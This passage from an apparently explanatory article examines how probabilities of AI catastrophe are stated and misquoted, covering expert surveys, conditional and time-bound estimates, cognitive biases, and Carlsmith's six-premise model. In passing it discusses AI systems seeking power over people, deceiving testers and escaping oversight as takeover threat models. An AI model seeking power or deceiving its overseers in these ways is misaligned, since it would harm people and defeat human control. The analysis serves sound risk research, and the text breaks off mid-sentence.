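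Neither 85% nor 93% is a sensible estimate, because the risks are not independent. Some partly describe the same event, as with the bioweapon. If the 18 risks were really four distinct catastrophes, each with a 10% chance and listed several times, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Other risks are links in a single chain of causes. For example, a race between companies causes harm through the unsafe systems they release, and those systems cause harm through their dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

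Risks that don't overlap may still depend on the same unknown, such as how capable AI becomes by 2030. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each of the 18 risks has a 19% chance of causing a catastrophe if progress is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now about 98% in the fast case and 17% in the slow one, or 57% overall. The danger is concentrated in the fast case, where several catastrophes would often happen together but count only once toward the overall figure.

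Dependence can also push the total up. If an early disaster frightened governments into shutting AI down, later ones would become less likely, so two catastrophes would be less likely to happen in the same future. Overlapping categories and common causes probably have a stronger effect here, which would put the total below 85%, but there is no way to tell from the study how far below.

The minimum holds for one person's probabilities, or for the average of a fixed group, but different experts rated different risks. Only 120 of the 272 experts listed dangerous capabilities among their areas of expertise. The researchers point out that people who specialize in a danger may be especially worried about it, so the full panel might have given that risk less than 21.5%. The confidence interval for the figure runs from 16.9% to 26.4%.

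### "At least 10 per cent" and "one in five"

In the University of Queensland press release *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, said the panel gave AI "at least a 10 per cent probability" of leading to catastrophe within five years. Later in the release, he explained that catastrophe meant any of three outcomes, which were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

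This version keeps the definition, but its percentage is misleadingly low. Each of 18 separate risks reached 10%. For AI as a whole, under business as usual, the same figures give "at least 21.5%". Noetel's statement is still true, but readers who hear "at least 10 per cent" are likely to conclude that the experts put the total near 10%, and nothing in the study supports that.

The news site Axios reported a higher number for a narrower event. Its article *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* begins with a "one-in-five chance" that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm "that could kill millions" within five years. That is close to the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. But those are probabilities of catastrophic harm, and AI could gain dangerous capabilities without causing any. If the sentence is meant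 to cover both risks, one in five is too low, because the chance of at least one is between 21.5% and 42.5%.

As a forecast of deaths, though, one in five is probably too high. Deaths were only one of the routes to a catastrophe, and the study has no separate figure for them, so its 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is an upper limit on the probability of a million deaths from that risk. Answers from LEAP's experts suggest that the probability is much lower. They gave 62% to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16%. An AI event that killed a million people by 2031 would account for only a small part of that 16%, and the same experts gave 0.3% to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030. Members of the Delphi panel may well be more pessimistic than LEAP's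 experts, but they did not say that AI had a one-in-five chance of killing millions.

Axios gives the full definition a few paragraphs later, along with the assumption that companies stay on their current course, so readers who stop at the first sentence miss both. In a summary under the same headline, the aggregator AINauten changed harm that "could kill millions" to harm "killing millions", removing the last sign that the deaths were only a possibility.

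Another problem with the headline is that the article's five risks are those with the highest average severity across all five levels of harm, not the five most likely to cause a catastrophe. The article's list omits misalignment, at about 17%, but includes false information, at 12.8%. Axios also reported that the chances remained above 10% even with mitigations. That is true of five risks in the study, but only three of them are on the article's list. With mitigations, competitive dynamics fell to 7% and false information to 10% or less, while environmental harm and inequality stayed above 10%.

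### Asking about mass death by itself

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard launched in September 2026, separates some of the outcomes that the Delphi study combines. Its forecasters are AI models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard reports each model's answers and the median.

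Its main question about AI concerns a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population and has AI as its proximate cause. A separate question asks about human disempowerment. The threshold for mass death is practically the same as LEAP's, so the answers can stand side by side:

| AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, median of four AI models (September 2026) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
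| LEAP, median expert (May–June 2026) | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The models' estimate of the risk by 2050 is three times the experts'. Both estimates are for almost the same event, so the gap seems to reflect a real difference in judgment about the risk. Nobody could infer such a difference from comparing LEAP's 2% with the Delphi study's 21.5%. The individual models' estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so the experts' 2% falls within their range.

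It's hard to say whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But a benchmark can only score forecasts whose outcomes are already known, so it is weak evidence of skill at forecasting 2050 or 2100.

For smaller disasters, AIRO goes back to thresholds that several kinds of harm can reach, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The institute warns that the resulting estimates "are not forecasts of deaths alone". That warning doesn't apply to the mass-death question, because money and lost privacy don't count toward it. The models' figures imply at least a 6% chance of mass death or disempowerment by 2050. A takeover that killed a tenth of humanity would count toward both, so someone would have to ask the models about the two together to find out how much higher the chance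 is.

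## Estimates that hold only under a condition or within a period

Two people can agree on what counts as an AI catastrophe and still be estimating the probability of different things. One may assume that somebody builds very powerful AI, or that governments do nothing to make it safer. They may also have different periods in mind, such as the next ten years or the rest of the century. People usually state these conditions and periods in a short phrase beside the number, and those who quote the number often leave the phrase out.

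### "If powerful AI is built"

Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance of disaster if somebody builds AGI. That figure contains no opinion on whether or when anybody will.

In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The question required a commercial AI system that outperforms a strong human professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier.

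Together these answers put the chance of AGI at 80% by 2100, 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. If we also assume that disaster either follows AGI quickly or never comes, and that there is no such risk without AGI, the researcher's 20% becomes 16% by 2100, 8% by 2050 and 4% by 2039. These results are rough because they multiply medians from separate questions, but quoting the 20% without its condition overstates the risk for all three dates. The error shrinks as AGI becomes more certain, and disappears once AGI exists.

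A table in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky's p(doom) as over 95%, with no condition. The same row names his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title makes the outcome conditional on someone building superintelligence. If the 95% carries the same condition, a reader who accepts it but sees a 30% chance that nobody builds superintelligence should put the risk closer to 67%.

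### "If nothing changes"

The Delphi study's count of 18 risks at or above 10% is conditional on business as usual. In the University of Queensland press release, Michael Noetel introduced the 10% with "Unless something changes". The summary line of the International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), apparently about the same study, gives a 20 percent chance of something "catastrophic" within five years without stating a condition.

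For dangerous capabilities, the panel's estimate was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with pragmatic mitigations. Someone who thought these two futures equally likely would put the risk at about 17%. Reporting 21.5% as a plain forecast assumes that business as usual will continue. Other futures are also possible, since governments might do more than the study's mitigations, or companies might become less careful.

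Paul Christiano's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover depends heavily on how hard people try to prevent it. In answers to readers in 2023, he explained that his list of estimates took into account that people would do their best to prevent disaster. On that basis, he gave a 15% chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build. If nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, he put the chance at about 50%, and if the lack of effort continued indefinitely, at perhaps 80 to 90%.

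Christiano also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent idea. Companies want products that do what customers ask, so they would do some safety work for commercial reasons, and it is hard to say which voluntary measures the condition rules out. The reader he was answering had given a figure of over 95%, and Christiano at first took the gap between 50% and 95% as a real disagreement. The reader replied that the 95% rested on a different assumption, that whatever people tried would be insufficient. That condition produces a higher number because it excludes every future in which modest efforts are enough.

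### The expert panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Turning a conditional estimate into an unconditional one takes two more numbers: how likely the condition is, and how large the risk is if the condition fails. In November 2026 Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, wrote that "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown" the chance that humanity is destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030 is similar to a coin toss. The headline of Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, kept the condition. A reader might accept Jurkovic's figure, expect a slowdown with 40% probability, and think that a slowdown would cut the risk to 10%. That reader's unconditional estimate is

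0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%.

This is an application of the law of total probability. The probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in each possible scenario, weighted by how likely each scenario is. With two scenarios for AI progress, it becomes

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe | slow) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe | rapid).

The scenarios must cover every possibility and must not overlap.

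LEAP asked its 2026 question about the death of a tenth of humanity under two assumptions about progress by 2030, as well as overall. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians for the experts:

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
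|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

If slow and rapid were the only possibilities, the figures for 2050 would reveal how likely the experts think rapid progress is. Writing r for that probability,

2% = (1 − r) × 1% + r × 5%, so r = 25%.

The same calculation gives an r of 24% from the 2030 column but 37.5% from the 2100 column. A single forecaster would have to use the same r in all three columns, because r is the chance of rapid progress by 2030.

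This may be partly because the two scenarios are far apart. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a sister survey that used three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers. People who expect something in between can choose a moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost all five-day jobs. Respondents still had to pick the best overall match, because AI could advance quickly in software and slowly in robotics.

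Economists in that survey gave an average of 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14% to rapid. With these weights, LEAP's overall 2% for 2050 would require a risk of about 1.9% in the moderate scenario:

0.386 × 1% + 0.474 × 1.9% + 0.14 × 5% ≈ 2%.

That value is plausible because it falls between 1% and 5%, so the panel's medians fit a 14% chance of rapid progress as well as they fit a 25% chance.

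LEAP's earlier question about the three scenarios can't settle the matter because the answers are predicted vote shares, not probabilities. In 2025, LEAP asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, and the average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. If everyone expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, for example, the candidate's chance of winning the election is much higher than 55%.

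The other part of the explanation is that medians need not obey the law, even if every forecaster does. Consider three imaginary experts:

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0% | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Ben | 1% | 2% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Chloe | 4% | 10% | 25% | 5.5% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 25% | 1.5% |

Each expert's row is consistent. The medians of the first three columns would give an overall risk of 2%, but the median of the overall risks is 1.5%, because Ben's answer is in the middle on one question and at the edge on another. Karger and colleagues checked each participant's forecasts for contradictions and, where they found any, asked the participant to reconsider. They then took the median for each question separately, so the medians were not guaranteed to be consistent with each other.

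Despite these complications, the conditional forecasts are more useful than the overall 2%, because a reader who disagrees about the pace of progress can change the weights. In the two-scenario version, a reader who thinks rapid progress is 60% likely would combine the panel's 1% and 5% into an overall 3.4%. Readers have some reason to change the weights, since Alexander (2026) observes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

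The gap between 1% and 5% does not show how much danger a deliberate slowdown would remove. Alexander compares the problem to an election. The economy may be worse in futures where the opposition wins, but only because a bad economy helped it win. Progress might likewise be slow because governments had become cautious about AI, and their caution would probably lower the risk in other ways too. A great war might also slow progress. A policymaker wants to know the effect of one of these causes, but the panel's 1% averages over all the reasons for slow progress.

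### "Within a decade" and "by 2100"

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes the estimate with its ten-year period. Shendruk also quotes it correctly, but a few lines later describes a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030". That date may have come from a different person's warning, which *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) had covered a few days earlier. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reports that people in the industry think AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", which could mean within ten years or by the end of the 2020s.

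To compare estimates with different deadlines, one can convert them to a yearly rate. If the chance of disaster is h in every year that humanity has survived so far, the chance of disaster within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

For 10% in ten years, h is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. It is slightly more than a tenth of 10% because the later years count only if the earlier ones passed safely. The table takes four ways of saying "10%" and counts from the end of 2026:

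| Estimate | Yearly rate | Within ten years | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by the end of 2030 | 2.6% | 23% | 86% |
| 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 10% | 54% |
| 10% by 2050 | 0.44% | 4.3% | 28% |
| 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 1.4% | 10% |

If the yearly risk is constant, moving Hubinger's deadline from 2036 to 2030 with the same probability makes that risk two and a half times as large. Similarly, an estimate of 10% for the next decade implies a yearly risk more than seven times that of an estimate of 10% for the century. A newspaper that prints "10%" for both makes the two forecasters appear to agree.

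A constant annual rate probably doesn't fit AI. Today's systems may be too weak to take over, which would make the risk low at first. It could rise steeply when AI becomes powerful enough and nobody yet knows how to control it, and then fall if people solve that problem. The AI-generated forecasts on AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, roughly follow this pattern. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the first twelve months at 0.01%. The longer forecasts imply an average of about 0.1% a year to the end of 2030, 0.3% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% a year after that. LEAP's overall medians imply a much steadier rate, between 0.06% and 0.09% a year, though the medians could also look this steady if each panel member expected a different decade to be dangerous.

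In the extreme case, a forecaster might think that either AI kills everyone by 2036 or humanity learns to control it for good. That forecaster could consistently give 10% for both the decade and the century. Without an assumption about timing, a 10% risk within ten years implies only that the risk by 2100 is at least 10%, and a 10% risk by 2100 sets only an upper limit of 10% on the risk within ten years. The 54% in the table therefore only illustrates what a steady risk adds up to, and is not Hubinger's estimate.

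Some estimates cover a period that starts with an event instead of a date. Christiano's 2023 figure for mass death covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives. As one reader pointed out, if powerful AI arrived in 2045 and caused mass death nine years later, Christiano's estimate would cover those deaths, but a forecast that stops at 2050 would not.

### The climate scenario that people took for a forecast

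Climate science has had a long public argument over estimates reported without their condition. Researchers study future warming by running their models on several possible paths of greenhouse gas emissions. The highest of the standard paths, RCP8.5, described a world that makes no effort to cut emissions and expands its use of fossil fuels, so that carbon dioxide levels almost triple by 2100 (Andrew King, 2026, *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*).

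RCP8.5 had no probability attached. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, notes that researchers have long called such model runs "projections" rather than predictions, because it is hard to foresee what people will do about emissions. RCP8.5 was near the top of the range even among futures without climate policy. Yet scientific and popular writing widely described it as "business as usual", according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021). That label suggests the world is on that path, and in 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in the journal *Nature* that it was misleading. In May 2026 Hausfather still thought this was "a reasonable criticism" of how people had used the scenario, and he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that nobody had ever intended it to mean business as usual.

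The misreading affected how people responded when scientists retired the scenario. In April 2026 the group that designs the next generation of emissions paths wrote that the highest emission levels "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emission trends. On May 17 President Trump responded with "GOOD RIDDANCE", as the science magazine Eos reported, and said that the United Nations' top climate committee had been wrong. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* replied that the committee, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, had neither developed the scenario nor called any scenario wrong. One Australian newspaper wrote that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts".

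When scientists retired RCP8.5, they dropped an assumption about emissions rather than finding that a forecast had failed. The retirement did not show whether the world would warm as much as the models indicated if emissions followed that scenario.

Some researchers say, with some justification, that RCP8.5 was never very plausible and object to crediting climate action with its disappearance. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5*, which shares authors with the 2020 article, argues that the path was unlikely from the beginning, so those who called it business as usual exaggerated the danger. It also argues that policy and cheap renewables then made the path even less likely.

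### Why a successful warning can look wrong

A warning that disaster is likely without precautions can prompt people to take them, and the disaster then doesn't happen. Suppose a worried adviser puts the risk at 50% without precautions and 5% with them, while a relaxed adviser puts it at 5% either way. The government takes the precautions and no disaster occurs. This outcome doesn't show which adviser was right, because both gave it a 95% chance with precautions.

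If the public remembers only "50%", however, the worried adviser seems to have given the actual outcome a 50% chance, and the relaxed adviser 95%. The quiet years then count as evidence of almost two to one against the worried adviser, even though that adviser may have been right.

The same could happen to Jurkovic's coin-toss estimate. If governments forced a substantial slowdown and AI had neither destroyed nor disempowered humanity by the end of 2030, the estimate would be untested.

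This reasoning also gives bad forecasters an excuse, since they can credit any quiet period to the precautions. Outsiders can at least check whether anyone took precautions and whether those had the expected measurable effects. In the climate case, they can look at emissions and the price of solar panels. There is no equally simple measure of how close the world came to an AI takeover.

### How to tell which figure a speaker means

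Quoting a bare percentage can be fair, because speakers often mean the unconditional figure. Christiano said he did in his 2023 list. Hubinger's sentence contains a deadline but no "if", so his 10% most naturally reads as already allowing for the chance that AI progress stalls or that safety work succeeds. Adding a condition to such an estimate is also a mistake. A reader who took Christiano's 15% as the risk if nobody tries to prevent a takeover would be using less than a third of the 50% he gave for that case. Multiplying Hubinger's 10% by the chance that AGI arrives would count that chance twice.

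The wording often shows whether an estimate is conditional. "If", "unless", "absent", "assuming" and "on current trends" introduce a condition, while "overall" and "all things considered" indicate that the speaker has weighed every scenario. Karger and colleagues use "all-things-considered" in this sense for their unconditional forecasts. In a survey, the condition may be in a scenario description at the top of the page, so reading only the sentence with the number can miss it. "AI could kill us all by 2030" gives a deadline but no probability.

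When the wording doesn't make clear whether an estimate is conditional, it helps to ask what news would change it. Suppose the major powers signed an effective treaty to slow AI development. Anyone who thought the treaty would help would have to lower an unconditional estimate. Jurkovic could keep the estimate of even odds, which assumes no slowdown, because the treaty would only make that assumption less likely to hold.

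## Why adding up parts and judging the whole give different answers

A forecaster can judge the probability of an AI catastrophe directly, or split the catastrophe into parts, judge each part and combine the results. The two methods often give different numbers when they should agree, even if one person makes every estimate on the same day.

Forecasters mostly split a risk into either alternatives, whose probabilities they add, or steps that must all happen, whose probabilities they multiply. Christiano used the first method, and the blogger with the 2.6% estimate used the second. Psychologists have studied how people handle both kinds of problem since the 1970s, mostly with questions unrelated to AI.

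### Fault trees and forgotten causes

A fault tree is a diagram of everything that could make a system fail. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people one for a car that won't start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch, and on average they put 7.8 under "all other problems".

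Other participants got a tree with three of the named branches missing, so those causes belonged under "all other problems". Judging by the first group's answers, that branch should have grown to 46.8 failures in one version of the short tree and 61.1 in the other, but it grew to only 14.0 and 22.7. People gave most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43. Professional mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing. When the researchers divided one branch into two, people assigned more failures to the pair than others had assigned to the single branch.

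A survey of AI dangers probably has the same problem. Respondents are likely to underrate dangers grouped under "other", and they may give a danger a higher total probability just because the questionnaire splits it into two items.

### Support theory and the unpacking effect

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

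P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A description that names its parts reminds people of evidence they would otherwise have missed. If A means the same as "A₁ or A₂", the theory therefore predicts

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

People judge an event more likely when its parts are listed, which is called the unpacking effect. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about a randomly chosen American who had died in the past year. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave it 58%. Those who judged the parts gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate was 32% when judged as a whole and 53% when the parts were added up.

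Experts are susceptible too. For *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Donald Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 doctors the record of a hospital patient. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of discharge, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average estimates for the four outcomes added up to 164%.

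Under the formula, P(A, B) and P(B, A) always add up to 100%. The theory therefore predicts inflated totals only when people judge three or more possibilities separately, not when they weigh an event against its opposite. Asking people about a dozen routes to an AI catastrophe and adding up their answers should give a higher total than asking them whether a catastrophe will happen.

Later experiments found exceptions. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, compared estimates for "disease" as a cause of death with estimates for longer descriptions of the same category. Naming common fatal diseases made little difference, but naming less typical ones, as in "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease", lowered the estimate. People seem to have judged the whole category by the less typical examples. Laura Macchi,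 Daniel Osherson and David Krantz (1999) found that the probabilities people give to two opposite answers can also add up to less than 100%. People who knew little about two liquids gave low probabilities to both answers when asked which had the higher freezing point.

Unpacking an event into a list of possible causes raises its estimated probability most reliably when the list includes plausible causes that people had overlooked. "AI kills most people, by self-replicating nanomachines or in some other way" might well get a lower probability than "AI kills most people", because many readers find nanomachines far-fetched.

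### The conjunction fallacy

A chain of steps can't be more likely than any one of its steps, but a good story can make it seem so. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second description, which fits her better, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

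Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the event was narrower.

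Maya Bar-Hillel had found a similar error in 1973 using bets on colored marbles drawn from urns instead of stories. Drawing a red marble seven times in a row from an urn that is 90% red has a probability of 0.9⁷, or 48%, and people preferred this bet to a plain 50% chance. They also preferred the 50% chance to a bet on at least one red marble in seven draws from an urn that is 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. They seemed to start from the probability of a single draw and adjust too little, so they overrated the chance of drawing red every time and underrated the chance of drawing it at least once.

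A detailed account of an AI takeover describes a series of steps that must all happen, so readers may find it more likely than the steps' combined probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps should correct this, but only if people estimate them well. Much of the argument about AI risk estimates is over whether they can.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith considered one type of catastrophe before 2070, in which AI systems seek power over people because of problems with their objectives. The systems he described make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

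| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
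| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He gave the third premise only 40%, partly because he expected tests to reveal many dangerous systems before deployment, unless the systems actively deceived the testers. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humans losing control. Still, a world that had failed to prevent that much damage would already be in serious trouble.

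By May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate had risen to more than 10%. He added this figure to the report without giving new probabilities for the premises, but modest increases would be enough to bring the total above 10%. Raising each 65% to 75%, the 80% to 92% and each 40% to 46%, while leaving the 95% unchanged, gives 10.4%. The total also depends on what has already happened. Someone who came to consider the first two premises certain, but kept his original figures for the other four, would get 9.9%.

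Carlsmith treated his total as imprecise. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever considerations were on his mind, and his highest plausible figures for the premises gave about 40%. He also regarded the product as a minimum, even for this type of catastrophe, because the disaster could still happen if some premises were false. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

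### What reviewers and superforecasters made of the same steps

Open Philanthropy collected reviews of the report, and twelve reviewers gave their own probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median between 2% and 3.5%. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose overall estimate was the lowest, gave 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth. Daniel Kokotajlo gave at least 75% to every premise and estimated the overall probability at 65%.

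Most reviewers' overall figures match the product of the probabilities they gave the premises, but Kokotajlo's is 21 points higher. His six probabilities (77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%) multiply to 44%. One of his objections to the report was that splitting an argument into many stages distorts the result.

The forecasting company Good Judgment then put the same questions to superforecasters, as Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* In September 2022, 21 of them answered on their own. They later compared arguments on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and everyone could update their forecasts in May 2023. Good Judgment also asked the forecasters whether their direct estimate of the catastrophe's probability differed from the product of the probabilities they gave the premises.

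| | Working alone, 2022 | After discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems possible and affordable | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion in damage | 30% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of these six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median overall estimate | 0.3% | 1% |

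Multiplying the parts gives a fifth of the overall estimate in the 2023 column but three times the overall estimate in the 2022 column. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other, so neither comparison shows how any one person's estimates of the parts relate to that person's overall estimate.

In 2022, about a dozen of the 21 forecasters gave an overall figure that matches the product of their own six answers, so they had probably just multiplied. Where the two clearly differed, the overall figure was usually higher. One forecaster's answers multiply to 0.4%, but that person put the overall risk at 15%. Another's multiply to 0.007%, with an overall figure of 5%. A third forecaster's overall figure was lower, at 12% compared with a product of 16%.

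The forecaster with the 5% total had answered 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises. If they meant the 5% for disempowerment as the chance that it happens at all, it would fit the overall figure, and multiplying it by the earlier premises would count the uncertainty in those premises twice. This is a guess about one anonymous respondent, but the mistake is easy to make in a long questionnaire.

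Carlsmith gave 95% to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' median in 2023 was 40%. He regarded this premise as largely a question of ethics rather than forecasting, and saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. His main example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's 50% estimates for the last two would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets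 gave him 74%.

Yudkowsky traces the multiple-stage fallacy to three errors. People don't consider how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had already happened. They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. And they avoid assigning very high probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the final estimate.

The first error can be large even if every answer seems reasonable. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a much stronger candidate than he looked, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with 45%. His chance of passing the first stage was then

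0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50%.

Someone who gave 50% to all six stages would get 1.6%, but the true chance of passing them all was

0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 8%.

Each success makes it more likely that he is the strong candidate. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two is 68%, close to the markets' estimate. Likewise, a world in which misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage would differ from today's in ways that a forecaster can easily overlook. Governments would have ignored or mishandled earlier warnings, and alignment would have proved difficult in practice. Both facts should raise the chance of the next step.

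*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue, gives an example of the third error on its own. An event with a true probability of 90% is divided into 24 steps. Someone who gives each step 95%, which sounds confident, ends up with 29% for the whole event. To reach 90%, they would need to give every step 99.6%.

Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had called his estimate of the prospects of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an egregious case. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were all conditional on the earlier steps and that every step was required. He noted that businesses often estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the shares that pass each stage, and that they do much better this way than by guessing the total. But businesses can count how many visitors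 pass each stage, which nobody can do for AI takeovers.

Carlsmith had anticipated the objection too. He warned that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go right or wrong, and that some events do have many necessary conditions. A commenter under the dialogue made the underlying mathematical point. The rule

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

is always true, however long the chain. The fallacy is in the numbers people put into it.

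The number of steps is therefore weak evidence against an estimate. Whether each step is necessary, and whether the forecaster estimated it assuming the earlier ones had happened, matter more. Max Harms, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies both tests to the blogger's five-step calculation, which gave 2.6%. The blogger wrote that an outside view leaves considerable uncertainty about many of the steps. Harms objects that a general feeling of uncertainty is no guide to a specific situation four steps into the future. He also lists routes to disaster that the five steps omit or cover poorly, such as a single rogue system among many well-behaved ones and a gradual loss of human influence.

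### Splitting survival instead of doom

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. They describe four:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

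Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. A pessimist who gives each story a 10% chance, assuming that the ones before it have failed, gets

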